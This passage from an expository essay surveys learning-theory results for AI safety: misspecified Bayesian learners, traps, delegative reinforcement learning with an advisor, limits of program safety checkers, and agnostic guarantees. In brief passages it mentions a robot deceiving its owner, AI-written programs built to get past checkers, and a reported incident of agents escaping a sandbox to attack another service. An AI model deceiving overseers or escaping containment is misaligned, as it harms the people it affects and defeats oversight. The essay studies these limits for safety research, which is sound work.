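| Model 2 | 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.037 |

Model 1 understates the risk of sinking by a factor of 100. Model 2 has that risk exactly right but is slightly wrong about punctuality. Model 1 is much closer to the truth overall, so the agent adopts it. After a thousand voyages, the odds in Model 1's favour are typically around $10^{14}$ to one. Each sinking multiplies the odds of Model 2 by 100, but the evidence about punctuality from about 125 voyages cancels that out, and sinkings happen on average once every thousand voyages.

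The agent now expects to make $1-5{,}000\times 0.00001=0.95$ per voyage, so it insures them all. It actually averages $1-5{,}000\times 0.001=-4$. The best policy is to decline and earn nothing, so the agent's regret grows by 4 per voyage forever. In ten thousand voyages it loses about 40,000 and sees about ten sinkings, where Model 1 predicts a tenth of one. A human underwriter would have rejected Model 1 long before then. But Bayes' rule only compares hypotheses with each other, so the agent keeps Model 1 because Model 2 predicts the data even worse.

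This example is contrived, and adding a third model with both numbers right or learning the two frequencies separately would fix it. But if P1 is correct, every feasible class gets something wrong, and the divergence weights an error by how often it shows up in the data, regardless of how much harm it does. Understating a small probability $p$ by a factor of $k$ adds only about $p\,(\ln k-1+1/k)$ to the divergence. If a sinking were a thousand times rarer and caused a thousand times the loss, the agent would lose just as much on average, but the divergence of Model 1 would fall to about 0.000004. A false model can therefore be badly wrong about the rare catastrophes that alignment researchers worry about most, with almost no increase in its divergence.

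Statisticians meet a milder form of this problem. With enough data, a standard regression gives the best forecasts by squared error, but it predicts the mean, and someone who cares about absolute error needs the median. In their supplementary material, Grünwald and van Ommen recommend building the relevant loss into the updating rule. The insuring agent could weight each model by the money it would have made by following that model. Model 2 would then get the most weight, because an agent following it would have declined. This works when the designers know the task beforehand and the agent can see how the choices it didn't make would have turned out. Grünwald and van Ommen see severe limits to this approach when one learner has to serve several unrelated purposes, as most people expect an advanced AI to do.

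### When Bayes misses even the closest hypothesis

The conditions of Berk's theorem are demanding for large classes. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extends the result to classes with infinitely many parameters, with one condition on the size of the class and another on how much prior weight lies near the closest hypotheses. Grünwald and van Ommen emphasize in the 2017 version of their paper that such theorems need much stronger conditions than are needed when the class contains the truth. Their experiments suggest what can happen when those conditions don't hold.

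In the simplest experiment, a learner fits a curve to points on a graph. It considers polynomials up to degree 50 and assumes the noise around the curve is equally large everywhere. The true curve is a flat line at zero. For each data point, the experimenters toss a fair coin. On heads, they pick a horizontal position at random and add noise to the height. On tails, they put the point at (0, 0), with no noise. The learner is wrong only about the noise. The flat line is in its class with plenty of prior weight, and about half the data lie exactly on it.

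Those easy points mislead the learner. After 100 points, its average curve wiggles well away from zero, and as data accumulate the posterior moves towards increasingly complicated polynomials. If the experimenters remove the easy points, the same learner does very well with half as much data.

The main experiment had 50 candidate variables, only four of which mattered. Averaged over the first 100 points or so, the learner's squared error was about three times that of the best hypothesis. The learner also predicted smaller errors than it made. It recovered with enough data, but this took much longer with 100 candidate variables than with 50. When the assumption about noise was correct, the additional variables made practically no difference.

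A posterior can move away from a hypothesis that is simple, favoured by the prior and closest to the truth because Bayes' rule favours good forecasts from the *mixture*, and a mixture can forecast better than any of its members. In the two-hypothesis coin example, an equal mixture of 1/3 and 2/3 gives the correct probability for each flip of a fair coin. In the regression, many wiggly curves that agree near zero and disagree elsewhere combine into a forecast that is confident at zero and less certain further out. This matches the uneven noise, which no single hypothesis can represent. The mixture therefore predicts well by the logarithmic measure even though nearly all its weight is on bad curves. Grünwald and van Ommen call misspecification "benign" when no mixture is closer to the truth than the best single hypothesis, and "bad" when one is.

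Their repair is to make the learner update more cautiously. They raise the probability that each hypothesis gives to the data to a power $\eta$, the *learning rate*, before applying Bayes' rule:

$$w_{\text{new}}(\nu)\;\propto\; w_{\text{old}}(\nu)\,\cdot\,\nu(\text{data})^{\eta}.$$

At $\eta=1$ this is ordinary Bayes, and at $\eta=0$ the learner never learns. To choose the rate, the SafeBayes algorithm predicts each data point from the earlier ones at a range of rates. It scores each rate by how well a single hypothesis drawn from the posterior would do on average, so a rate doesn't score well just because a mixture of bad hypotheses predicts well. In the polynomial experiment it picked a rate of about 0.4. SafeBayes did far better than ordinary Bayes when the class was wrong and about as well when it was right. Choosing the rate by ordinary Bayesian methods did not work.

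At a low enough rate, the new rule is mathematically equivalent to ordinary Bayesian updating on a different class that does contain the truth. This explains both the rule's success and its limits. The right rate depends on the unknown truth, and SafeBayes has been proven to find it only under fairly restrictive conditions. The theory also assumes independent observations from a fixed source, which an acting agent does not get. The only benefit of a lower rate is that it can help a learner reach the closest hypothesis. The insuring agent has already reached it, so a lower rate would only postpone its losses.

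### Possible and typical

The experimenters describe their main setting as "evilly chosen". They could use only finite classes and finite samples, so they do not prove that the learner would go wrong forever, although Grünwald and Langford had proved this for a related, more artificial classification problem. The problem persisted on a smaller scale when the easy points also had a little noise. The 2017 paper also cites work by De Heide on several real data sets where SafeBayes substantially beat ordinary Bayes. This is some evidence that bad misspecification occurs outside artificial experiments, though it concerns regression and does not show how common the problem is.

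The other examples don't show how often a learner fails when the truth is outside its class, because the people who build them know the truth and look for a class that fails on it. Most working statisticians use models they know to be false and get useful answers. But the insured ship is still a counterexample to any claim that a Bayesian agent will make good decisions merely because its class contains a close approximation to the world. Experiments, including those on language models, are needed to find out how often real misfits resemble the ship rather than the alternating coin.

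## Impossibility results that hold even when the truth is in the class

Suppose P1 is wrong, and the designers put an exact description of the house on the robot's list. The robot's forecasts then become correct in the long run, by Blackwell and Dubins's theorem. This doesn't guarantee a good regret bound, because the robot may do something irreversible before it has learned enough, or it may need an extremely long time to learn.

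### Two buttons

A robot faces two buttons, A and B. In environment 1, A leads to a room where the robot earns 1 per step forever, and B leads to a room where it earns nothing forever. In environment 2, the rooms are swapped. The hypothesis class contains only these two environments.

Let $p$ be the probability that the robot's policy presses A. The robot has seen nothing yet, so $p$ is the same in both environments. An agent that knew the environment would earn $T$ in the $T$ steps after the press. The robot's expected regret is therefore

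$$R_1(T)=(1-p)\,T,\qquad R_2(T)=p\,T,\qquad R_1(T)+R_2(T)=T .$$

The larger of the two regrets is at least $T/2$. Whatever the robot's policy and however fast its hardware, its regret grows linearly with time in at least one of the environments, although either would be trivial to learn by itself. As *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out, the class of all computable environments contains pairs like this, so AIXI has no regret bound over its own class. From the first step after the press, the robot knows which environment it is in and forecasts perfectly, but it can't use the knowledge.

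*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy 2019) describes two ways learning theorists usually avoid this problem. Some assume that the environment has no traps. Others divide time into episodes, and either let the environment reset after each one or measure each episode's regret from wherever the agent is when it starts. By that last measure, a robot that pressed the wrong button in the first episode has no regret in the second, because no policy could earn any reward from inside the empty room. Algorithms with such guarantees for a broad enough class of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter. This is harmless in a video game but unacceptable for a spacecraft or a surgical robot, unless a simulation can reproduce everything that might go wrong.

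Traps are also more common when other agents are present, because those agents remember what the learner has done. For example, a robot that has deceived its owner can't return to the state in which she had no reason to distrust it.

### Doing well on average is hard to compute

This may not trouble a committed Bayesian, who only asks that the agent do as well as possible on average under its prior. With two equally likely environments, every policy for pressing the buttons is equally good by that standard. The standard is always well defined, but meeting it can take far too much computation. According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, once traps are possible, even coming close to Bayes-optimal behaviour is NP-hard, including for an agent with only a few deterministic hypotheses. Most computer scientists believe that no efficient method exists for any NP-hard problem, since one would also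 solve a huge family of problems that have resisted decades of attempts.

A small example shows where the difficulty comes from. A robot walks past a row of $n$ switches and sets each one up or down. One of $N$ equally likely rules is in force, each of the form "switch 3 up, or switch 7 down, or switch 12 up". As soon as the robot's settings satisfy the rule, it enters a room where it receives a reward of 1 per step forever. If it reaches the end of the row first, it drops into a cellar where it receives no reward forever. The robot knows all $N$ rules, and each one defines a deterministic environment with only $n+2$ states.

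Until a door opens, the robot learns only that its settings so far have not satisfied the rule. Its policy is therefore effectively a list of $n$ settings, and its long-run expected reward per step is the share of the $N$ rules that the list satisfies. The best policy averages 1 if some list satisfies every rule, and at most $1-1/N$ otherwise. If we had an efficient method for finding a policy less than $1/N$ short of the best, we could use it to determine whether some list satisfies every rule. Determining this is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-hard.

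The problem is hard only because the robot has a single attempt. If a path back to the first switch replaces the cellar, the robot can set every switch up and, if no door opens, go round again and set every switch down. Each rule accepts at least one switch in an up or a down position, so one of the two rounds must open a door.

The result concerns the worst case, so an efficient algorithm might still guarantee a fixed fraction of the best average reward. Kosoy lists finding such algorithms as one of her research directions. But a designer who gives up on regret bounds because of traps can't assume that Bayes-optimal behaviour is available instead.

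### Guessing a password

Suppose the designers rule out traps as well. The robot sits at a terminal with two keys, 0 and 1, and types $n$ digits. If they match the password, the terminal unlocks and gives a reward of 1 per step for as long as the robot leaves it unlocked. If they don't, the terminal clears and the robot starts again, having lost only a few steps.

Kosoy would like a regret bound that depends on how much there is to learn, measured by the length $K$ of the shortest description of the environment. The hope is reasonable. She cites Russo and Van Roy, who showed that regret in bandits grows with the square root of the prior's entropy, which also measures the amount of information to be learned. The bound would have the form

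$$R(T)\;\le\; C\,K^{a}\,D^{b}\,T^{c},\qquad c<1,$$

where $D$ is the diameter, and $C$, $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants.

For the terminal, both $K$ and $D$ are small. The description consists of the $n$ digits of the password plus a fixed number of bits for the terminal's rules. From any state, the robot can reach any other in at most about $2n$ steps. But there are $2^n$ possible passwords, and a failed attempt rules out only one. In $2^n$ steps the robot can complete at most $2^n/n$ attempts, so it has at most a $1/n$ chance of having found a randomly chosen password. An agent that knew the password would have earned about $2^n-n$ by then. Averaged over passwords, the robot's regret is therefore at least about

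$$\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)\,(2^n-n).$$

At $T=2^n$, the proposed bound is a polynomial in $n$ times $2^{cn}$. Since $c$ is less than 1, this is smaller than the regret for at least one password once $n$ is large, so no algorithm can satisfy a bound of this form. With 40 binary digits and one keystroke a second, the robot would need about 700,000 years on average to find the password.

The bound $dS\sqrt{AT}$ for Markov decision processes still holds, because it grows with the number of states, and the terminal has about $2^n$ of them. But any detailed model of the world has so many states that designers would like a bound that doesn't depend on their number.

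### Separating what can be learned from what is random

Failing to guess a random 40-digit password doesn't show a lack of intelligence, so Kosoy concludes that the fault lies in how theorists state the guarantee. She proposes distinguishing *epistemic* uncertainty, which an agent can hope to reduce by learning, from *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from chance, and treating uncertainty about the password as aleatoric.

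Bayesian regret already makes such a distinction, since it depends on how the designers divide the prior into hypotheses. If they use one hypothesis for each password, the benchmark agent knows the password but the robot doesn't. They could instead use a single hypothesis in which fair coin flips determine the digits. The robot's forecasts and best policy would stay the same, but the benchmark agent would also have to guess, so a Bayes-optimal robot would have no regret.

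The same change removes the two-button problem. If the hypothesis is that a coin decided which button is good, there is only one environment, and pressing either button is optimal in it. But the robot still ends up in the empty room half the time. A designer who may describe any ignorance as chance can prove zero regret for an agent that has learned nothing, so the line between ignorance and chance can't be left to the designer's preference.

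Kosoy suggests separating structure from noise with a measure called *sophistication*. One way to describe a string of symbols is to give a program that halts on every input, together with an input that makes it print the string. Among the pairs whose combined length is close to that of the shortest possible description, the length of the shortest program is the string's sophistication. This measures how much structure the string has, and the rest of the description is noise. For the terminal, the program contains the rules of the game, and the input is the password. A regret bound could then depend separately on the amounts of structure and noise. The password game shows that the bound would have to grow exponentially with the amount of noise, but it might grow slowly with the amount of structure.

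So far no theorem supports this hope, and Kosoy notes that the threshold for "close" may need to be chosen carefully. She also describes work by Ronca and De Giacomo, who avoid password games by assuming that an agent acting at random would probably reach every state. This is a useful start, but the assumption excludes any environment where progress requires a long sequence of correct steps.

### An advisor who knows where the traps are

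No algorithm can work out which button is safe, so someone has to tell it. In delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can pass any decision to an advisor, who acts in its place while the agent watches. Kosoy calls an advisor *ε-sane* if, in every state, she never takes an action that destroys long-run value and takes a long-term optimal action with probability greater than ε. An advisor with an ε of 0.1 can take suboptimal actions almost 90% of the time, as long as none of them destroys long-run value.

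Like the agent that Leike studied, this one repeatedly draws a hypothesis at random from its beliefs and acts on it. It drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold. If any remaining hypothesis implies that the advisor would never take the agent's next action, the agent delegates to the advisor instead.

In the two-button example, suppose the agent draws environment 1 and wants to press A. A sane advisor would never press A in environment 2, so the agent delegates. The advisor presses A, which rules out environment 2 after a single delegation.

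For the general theorem, let $H$ be the agent's horizon, roughly the number of future steps it cares about. (Formally, a reward $n$ steps ahead counts for $\gamma^n$, and $H=1/(1-\gamma)$.) There are $N\ge2$ hypotheses, each combining a Markov decision process with a description of how the advisor behaves in it. They share the same finite sets of states and actions, the same starting state and the same rewards, and in each of them the advisor is ε-sane. Write $|A|$ for the number of actions and $\bar t$ for a measure of how costly non-fatal mistakes are, averaged over the hypotheses. Assume that $H$ is long enough for long-term optimal actions to be exactly the optimal ones, and that

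$$H\;\ge\;\frac{N^2\ln N}{(\bar t+1)^3}\,\max\!\Big(\frac1\varepsilon,\,|A|\Big).$$

Then there is a policy whose regret, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is in every one of the $N$ environments below

$$C\left(\frac{N^6\,\ln N\,\big(\tfrac1\varepsilon+|A|\big)(\bar t+1)}{H}\right)^{1/4},$$

where $C$ is a fixed constant. Total regret thus grows like $H^{3/4}$, more slowly than the horizon. With high probability, the number of delegations grows only like $H^{1/4}$. If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the agent asks for help only about ten times as often.

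This is a frequentist guarantee that holds in the presence of traps, but the factor $N^6$ makes it useful only for short lists. Suppose there are four actions, ε is 0.1, and, generously, $C$ is 1 and non-fatal mistakes carry no penalty. With three hypotheses, the bound rules nothing out until the horizon reaches about 11,000 steps. With 100 hypotheses, it takes about $6\times10^{13}$ steps, or two million years at one step a second. The theorem also assumes realizability, since the list must contain a true description of both the environment and the advisor.

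The advisor's sanity is the assumption most open to doubt. In the comments on Kosoy's 2018 agenda, a critic objected that an advisor who acts sensibly alone may not do so once the AI has changed the situation. For instance, the AI might be halfway through building a nuclear reactor when the advisor knows nothing about reactors. Kosoy agreed that this was a real problem and suggested that the advisor keep a diary of her reasoning, which the AI would learn to continue. An advisor would not build a reactor without reading an explanation of how it works, so an AI that imitates her caution would have to write such an explanation first. The critic replied that this was essentially a demand for transparency. Kosoy agreed, but thought that transparency would emerge from the learning set-up without separate techniques. Nobody in the exchange offered a formal analysis, and an explanation that reassures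 the advisor could still be wrong.

In a comment on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Kosoy says she deliberately starts with assumptions that are too generous and then removes them. An earlier protocol required that the best action be the one the user was most likely to take. Delegative reinforcement learning "only" requires that the user sometimes takes the best action and never enters a trap. The shared-keyboard proposal that Byrnes discusses requires even less.

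### Expanding a set of safe actions

The designers might supply a list of actions they know to be safe instead of an advisor. For example, a robot that knows the hall is safe can walk along it and look into the kitchen from the doorway. If the floor is dry, it adds entering the kitchen to its list, and from the kitchen it may be able to check the stairs. Kosoy calls this the *expanding safety envelope*. The agent needs at least one known safe action in every state it can reach by safe actions. The guarantee would compare the agent with the best policy that uses only actions the agent can discover to be safe in this way.

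That benchmark may be very low. If the only route to the washing machine crosses a floor that the robot can't inspect from a safe place, a robot that never does the laundry has no regret. With the two buttons, there is no safe action to start from, so the approach doesn't apply. A rich prior is another problem, because it will usually contain some hypothesis in which the next step is fatal. The agent can then establish safety only approximately, and Kosoy expects that guaranteeing any optimality for an agent that sometimes takes risks would be intractable.

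An advisor and a list of safe actions both give the agent knowledge that it could not safely acquire by itself. If that knowledge is wrong, the agent may enter a trap despite a valid proof. Learning outside the hypothesis class has its own lower bounds in addition to these problems.

### Do people avoid disasters by learning or by thinking?

Kosoy pointed out in her 2018 agenda that somebody must have learned where the traps are without an advisor. Children can explore because their parents keep them away from cliffs, and the parents learned from earlier generations, but humanity as a whole had no parent. She suggested that people survived mainly because their environment was favourable. A small group could rarely do anything that would ruin all of humanity, and large groups rarely coordinate to try something new and dangerous. Human history would then resemble learning in episodes, with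 each life as one episode. She remarked that this was a bad sign for humanity's chances of surviving AI.

Jessica Taylor, debating the agenda with Kosoy in the comments, answered that people plainly avoid traps by thinking. For example, they restricted the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and have so far avoided nuclear war, without experiencing either disaster first. Kosoy replied that by "learning" she meant only that the agent starts without knowing the true environment, however it works internally. She was asking what any algorithm, including one that thinks, could guarantee. She also believed that people had restricted the ozone-destroying chemicals only after some damage was visible, and that no small group could have used them to destroy humanity quickly.

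Kosoy then put the two-button problem to Taylor, in which one button leads to Heaven and the other to Hell, and asked which assumption would exclude one of the two environments. Taylor would exclude neither, and proposed giving up on guarantees that hold in every environment and maximizing expected utility under a fixed prior, as AIXI does. She argued that guarantees of eventual optimality suit bounded problems but not decisions that steer a whole civilization.

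Kosoy objected that optimizing under a prior seems computationally feasible mainly where the class is learnable anyway, and the NP-hardness result supports this. She also worried about what she called "Bayesian paranoia", the failure of AIXI with a dogmatic prior. The first people to experiment with electricity could not have shown that their experiments were safe, and some optimism of that kind has served humanity well. If an agent does well in this world, a theory of intelligence ought to explain why. Taylor thought evolution could explain it, since many priors arose and one that worked survived. She conceded that the existence of any simple prior that works in this universe still needs an explanation.

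Kosoy tried to state the required optimism formally, as an assumption that the world comes in layers, each of which an agent can explore safely once it has studied the earlier ones. Taylor did not object to studying such worlds, but she would object to treating an algorithm as safe in the real world just because it was safe in those. Her objection seems right, at least for an AI that can create new dangers faster than anyone can study the old ones. Kosoy admitted that her assumption might amount to little more than assuming that the prior is learnable.

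### What no checker can do for every program

The remaining limit applies to anyone trying to prove an AI safe. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. This does not rule out proving that a particular AI is safe, though readers sometimes conclude that it does. Two recent papers help clarify what the theorem implies.

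Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper who must read a program's code and decide whether it may run. A set of programs is *confirmable* if some algorithm eventually accepts every member and never accepts anything else, though it may run forever on non-members. The first theorem assumes a programming language that can express any computation, with no limit on time or memory, and covers three rules.

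| Rule | Are violations confirmable? | Is compliance confirmable? |
|---|---|---|
| The program never performs a forbidden operation | Yes, but not decidable | No |
| Its published output is the same for both values of a secret bit | No | No |
| It eventually gives a valid answer to every input | No | No |

Under the first rule, a program that runs any given computation and then performs the forbidden operation is safe exactly when that computation never halts. Running a computation can confirm that it halts. If some method could also confirm every computation that never halts, running the two side by side would decide the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. For example, suppose a program searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true,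 which no gatekeeper can currently certify.

Further theorems show that evidence can confirm a program's compliance with a rule about visible behaviour only if a finite record of events settles the question and a machine can list the records that do. Any correct rulebook of $n$ bits omits some compliant program of about $n$ bits. A time limit makes every rule decidable, but a checker that is always right must then run for essentially the whole limit on some program. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the obstruction comes from adversarial programs rather than typical ones. This is reassuring for ordinary software, but less so for programs written by an AI that has a reason to get past the checker.

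Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, consider using an AI to search for flaws, with a proposer that suggests candidate exploits and a verifier that tests each one. The claim that an exploit exists is a $\Sigma_1$ statement, which a single example can prove in finite time. The claim that none exists is a $\Pi_1$ statement, which covers infinitely many cases. They prove that if the set of programs with an exploit is undecidable, then any computable proposer with a computable limit on its number of attempts will report "none found" for infinitely many programs that have one. A better proposer finds more flaws within its limit, but failing to find one still doesn't prove that none exists. They cite the sandbox that OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026 on their way to attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI says that it had tested and validated the sandbox, and that the agents got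 out by chaining previously unknown vulnerabilities.

All these theorems are about methods that must work for every program. For a single fixed program, whether it is safe has one answer, and undecidability doesn't apply. A true $\Pi_1$ statement can have a short proof. Anyone can verify, for example, that a program will never open a safe if it contains no instruction that could open one and no way to acquire one. In any given consistent system, some safe programs can't be proved safe, but designers don't have to build those. They can choose a design together with its proof and reject whatever they can't certify, including the harmless program that tests Goldbach's conjecture. Pérez-Acle reaches a similar conclusion, since a gatekeeper only needs a checkable list that includes everything it must admit and nothing it must refuse. An AI that rewrites its own code would need a new proof for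 each version, or one proof that covers every version it could produce.

A learning agent is also a program, so a regret bound for one chosen agent is something people can prove and a machine can check. But Kang and Kim note that no such verifier exists for what a machine learns from data, because the true probabilities depend on the world rather than on mathematical definitions. A machine could therefore confirm every line of the proof about the laundry robot without detecting the dog.

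## Guarantees relative to the best hypothesis in the class

The dog undermines only theorems that assume it isn't there. Learning theorists have long had theorems without that assumption, which is the strongest reason to think that alignment needs no new theory. An *agnostic guarantee* bounds how much worse a learner does than the best hypothesis in its class, even if none of the hypotheses is true. If such guarantees existed for agents in the physical world, P1 would matter little, because designers could prove something useful about a robot whose models were all false.

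### Choosing among imperfect classifiers

Suppose the robot photographs the hall and has to classify each picture as "clear" or "blocked". Its designers have $N$ candidate classifiers and $m$ labelled pictures, drawn independently from one fixed source. They keep the candidate that makes the fewest mistakes on those pictures.

If one candidate is perfect, the one they keep makes no mistakes on the sample. A candidate with a true error rate above $\varepsilon$ gets all $m$ pictures right with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is less than $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. The probability that any such candidate survives is therefore at most $N e^{-\varepsilon m}$. If we set this equal to $\delta$ and solve for $\varepsilon$, we find that with probability at least $1-\delta$

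$$\text{error of the chosen classifier}\;\le\;\frac{\ln N+\ln(1/\delta)}{m}.$$

If no candidate is perfect, a mistake no longer rules a candidate out, and the designers have to compare estimated error rates. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent observations strays from its expected value, all $N$ estimates are within $\sqrt{\ln(2N/\delta)/(2m)}$ of the truth with probability at least $1-\delta$. The estimates for the chosen candidate and the best one can both be wrong by that much, so

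$$\text{error of the chosen classifier}\;\le\;\text{error of the best}+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2N/\delta)}{m}}.$$

With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 pictures and 95% confidence, the first bound is about 0.001 and the excess in the second is about 0.046. Without realizability, the designers would need about 21 million pictures to reduce that excess to 0.001. The number of candidates still matters very little, since having a million instead of a thousand only raises the excess to 0.059.

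Similar results hold for many infinite classes. In *Realizable Learning is All You Need*, Hopkins, Kane and colleagues (2021) showed how to convert any learner that works when the truth is in the class into one that works when it isn't. Their method collects some unlabelled pictures and runs the learner on every labelling that some hypothesis in the class would produce. It then tests the resulting classifiers on new labelled pictures and keeps the best. One of the labellings comes from the best hypothesis in the class. On that labelling the learner's assumption is true, so the learner probably produces a close copy of the best hypothesis. Hopkins and colleagues extend the method to many other learning problems, though it has trouble with some, such as learning that must keep the training data private. *Private Realizable-to-Agnostic Transformation with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* (2025)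 addresses that case.

The conversion needs little more data than agnostic learning usually takes, but it can need an enormous amount of computation, since $n$ pictures can have up to $2^n$ labellings. No better method is likely to work for every class. Halfspaces, which separate two kinds of item with a flat boundary, are easy to learn if a perfect one exists, but finding a nearly optimal one is NP-hard otherwise. Kosoy's case for P1 rests on limited computing power, so a remedy that assumes unlimited computing power doesn't fully answer her.

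### Hedge

The classifier bounds still assume a fixed source of pictures, but an algorithm called Hedge works without that assumption. It combines the advice of $N$ hypotheses over $T$ rounds as follows.

1. Give every hypothesis a weight of 1.
2. In each round, pick a hypothesis at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and follow its advice.
3. Observe the loss, between 0 and 1, that each hypothesis would have had in that round.
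4. Multiply each hypothesis's weight by $e^{-\eta\ell}$, where $\ell$ is its loss, and go on to the next round.

With $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln N/T}$, Hedge's expected loss exceeds that of the best single hypothesis by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}}.$$

The proof tracks the total weight. Let $L$ be Hedge's expected loss over all $T$ rounds and $L^*$ the loss of the best hypothesis. The total weight starts at $N$ and ends no lower than the best hypothesis's final weight, $e^{-\eta L^*}$. In each round, the logarithm of the total weight falls by at least $\eta$ times Hedge's expected loss that round, minus $\eta^2/8$. Together these give $L-L^*\le \ln N/\eta+\eta T/8$, and the chosen $\eta$ minimizes the right-hand side.

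For 1,000 hypotheses and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 186, or less than 0.02 per round. The proof doesn't require the losses to follow a probability distribution. An opponent who knows the weights can even choose the losses, as long as the opponent can't foresee the random pick. When the runs of Gelb's coin keep doubling in length, a learner using Laplace's rule loses about 350,000 of its first million bets. Hedge with 1,000 betting rules, including one that bets the last flip will repeat, would lose at most about 1,900 on average, even though none of its rules describes the coin exactly.

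### Patterns in an uncomputable world

Hedge does well only if some hypothesis does well overall. But a world may be partly regular and partly unpredictable by any hypothesis in the class. For example, every even-numbered bit in a sequence might copy the one before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable pattern. This sequence is outside even the Solomonoff prior's class, but a child would soon learn to predict the even-numbered bits.

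Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, proved that a Solomonoff predictor learns any computable rule that predicts some of the bits, abstains on the rest and is always right when it predicts. If the rule makes infinitely many predictions, the probability the predictor assigns to the correct bit at those places tends to 1, whatever the other bits are. The proof turns each program that contradicts the rule into one that halts at its first mistake, and the share of the prior's weight on programs that halt tends to zero along any infinite sequence.

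This guarantee holds outside the hypothesis class, but it is hard to build on. Experts had failed to answer the question for six years. The theorem gives no rate of learning, and Lattimore and colleagues left open the case where the pattern holds only with some probability. The theorem also requires rescaling the predictor's probabilities of 0 and 1 so that they add up to 1. The original Solomonoff predictor reserves some probability for the sequence ending, because some programs halt or get stuck, and without the rescaling its forecasts for the even bits may never converge.

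An agent can perform well throughout its hypothesis class and still behave stupidly outside it. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes an agent whose class contains only bandits. One of its two actions always gives a loss 1 higher than the other. The agent takes the worse action as long as its observations alternate strictly between 0 and 1, and switches permanently to the better one after the first deviation. In any bandit, the alternation soon breaks, so the agent's expected regret over its whole life is never more than about 2.2. In a world where the observations always alternate, the agent takes the worse action forever.

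A Bayes-optimal agent can also fail in this way. In another example, the agent's observations spell out in Morse code that it will get a large reward if it keeps taking the low-reward action until a certain date. The reward never comes, and the agent instead receives an apology and a new promise. With a suitably contrived prior, the agent complies for a sizeable part of its life, even though its class is learnable and contains no traps. A Solomonoff prior might prevent this, as it does for the even bits, but nobody has proved that it does for an agent that weighs future rewards.

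### When actions change the data

Hedge has to observe the loss every hypothesis would have had. Suppose the robot uses Hedge in the house with the dog, and its two hypotheses are "always take the hall" and "always take the kitchen". A camera shows it both passages each morning. The robot uses each passage about half the time, so the dog blocks each one on about half the mornings, and the robot runs into the dog about half the time. By Hedge's measure, the robot has almost no regret. But if it had taken the hall every day, it would have found the dog there every morning after the first. Hedge's bound still holds, but it compares the robot's losses with those each hypothesis would have had on mornings shaped by the robot's own choices, which differ from the losses the robot would have had by following either hypothesis throughout.

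A proper agnostic guarantee compares an agent's reward with the reward each policy would earn if the agent actually followed it. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis on such guarantees, gives practical reasons for wanting them. One is that it is often hard to verify that a class is realizable. Another is that any class of models can be turned into an equally large class of policies by taking the best policy for each model, so a theory about policies requires no more than a theory about models.

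Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, studied an agent that practises in episodes of $H$ steps and then has to choose a policy almost as good as the best in its class. In the worst case, with $A$ actions, $S$ states and $N$ policies, it needs a number of episodes of order

$$\frac{\min\{A^H,\;N,\;SA\}}{\varepsilon^2}$$

to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best. For classifiers, the corresponding number grows with $\ln N$. With a million policies, that is the difference between 14 and a million. One labelled picture tests every classifier, but one episode only tests policies that would have taken the same actions. With two actions and 40 steps, an agent acting at random matches a given policy about once in a trillion episodes.

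Some classes are much easier. Jia and colleagues define a class's *spanning capacity* as the largest number of state-action pairs that its policies can reach at a single step, in any deterministic environment. If the policies can reach 1,000 such pairs, a reward could be hidden at any of them, and the agent would have to search. But suppose each policy in a class presses a button in one particular state and nowhere else. The capacity of that class is only $H+1$, however many states there are. When the agent has a simulator that can start from any state, the capacity determines how much data the agent needs, up to factors of $H$ and $\ln N$.

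Without a simulator, modest capacity does not guarantee efficient learning. Jia and colleagues construct environments that resemble an enormous collection of combination locks, with one presented at random in each episode. The agent almost never sees the same lock twice, so it can't go back and try another combination. The number of episodes it needs grows exponentially in $H$, although the class's capacity grows much more slowly. Efficient learning is possible if the class has both modest capacity and a small core of policies from which every other policy departs only after passing through one of a few states. Designers can check this condition without knowing the environment because it depends only on the policies.

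*The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari, 2025) found that better access to the environment doesn't always make learning tractable. For general policy classes, the problem stays intractable if the agent can return to any state it has already seen, even when the class contains the best policy, or if it can instead start episodes from a well-spread sample of states. The paper gives an efficient method that uses both kinds of access, for environments in which a few hidden states generate everything the agent observes. A robot in a simulator could have both, but nobody can return the real world to an earlier state after an AI has acted in it.

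### Classes that are nearly right

Designers may settle for a class that is close to the truth. In reinforcement learning, the class often consists of *value functions*, which estimate the total future reward from each state and action. A common choice is a weighted sum of $d$ measured features, such as the robot's distance from the washing machine.

Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) proved in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that an agent may need a number of episodes exponential in $H$ to find a good policy, even if such sums approximate the value of every policy with an error of order $\sqrt{H/d}$. With $H = 40$ steps and $d = 4{,}000$ features, that error is around 0.1, ignoring constants, on a scale where the total reward is at most 1. The result holds even if the agent knows where each action leads and only the rewards are unknown. A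 learner given data from a fixed source could use the same features efficiently, but the agent doesn't know which situations a good policy would lead to, so it doesn't know where its estimates need to be accurate.

Du and colleagues add that almost any set of features produces such a hard case, so the result is difficult to dismiss as an anomaly. Later work has not removed the obstacle, and *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability* (2025) still lists the bound in its survey.

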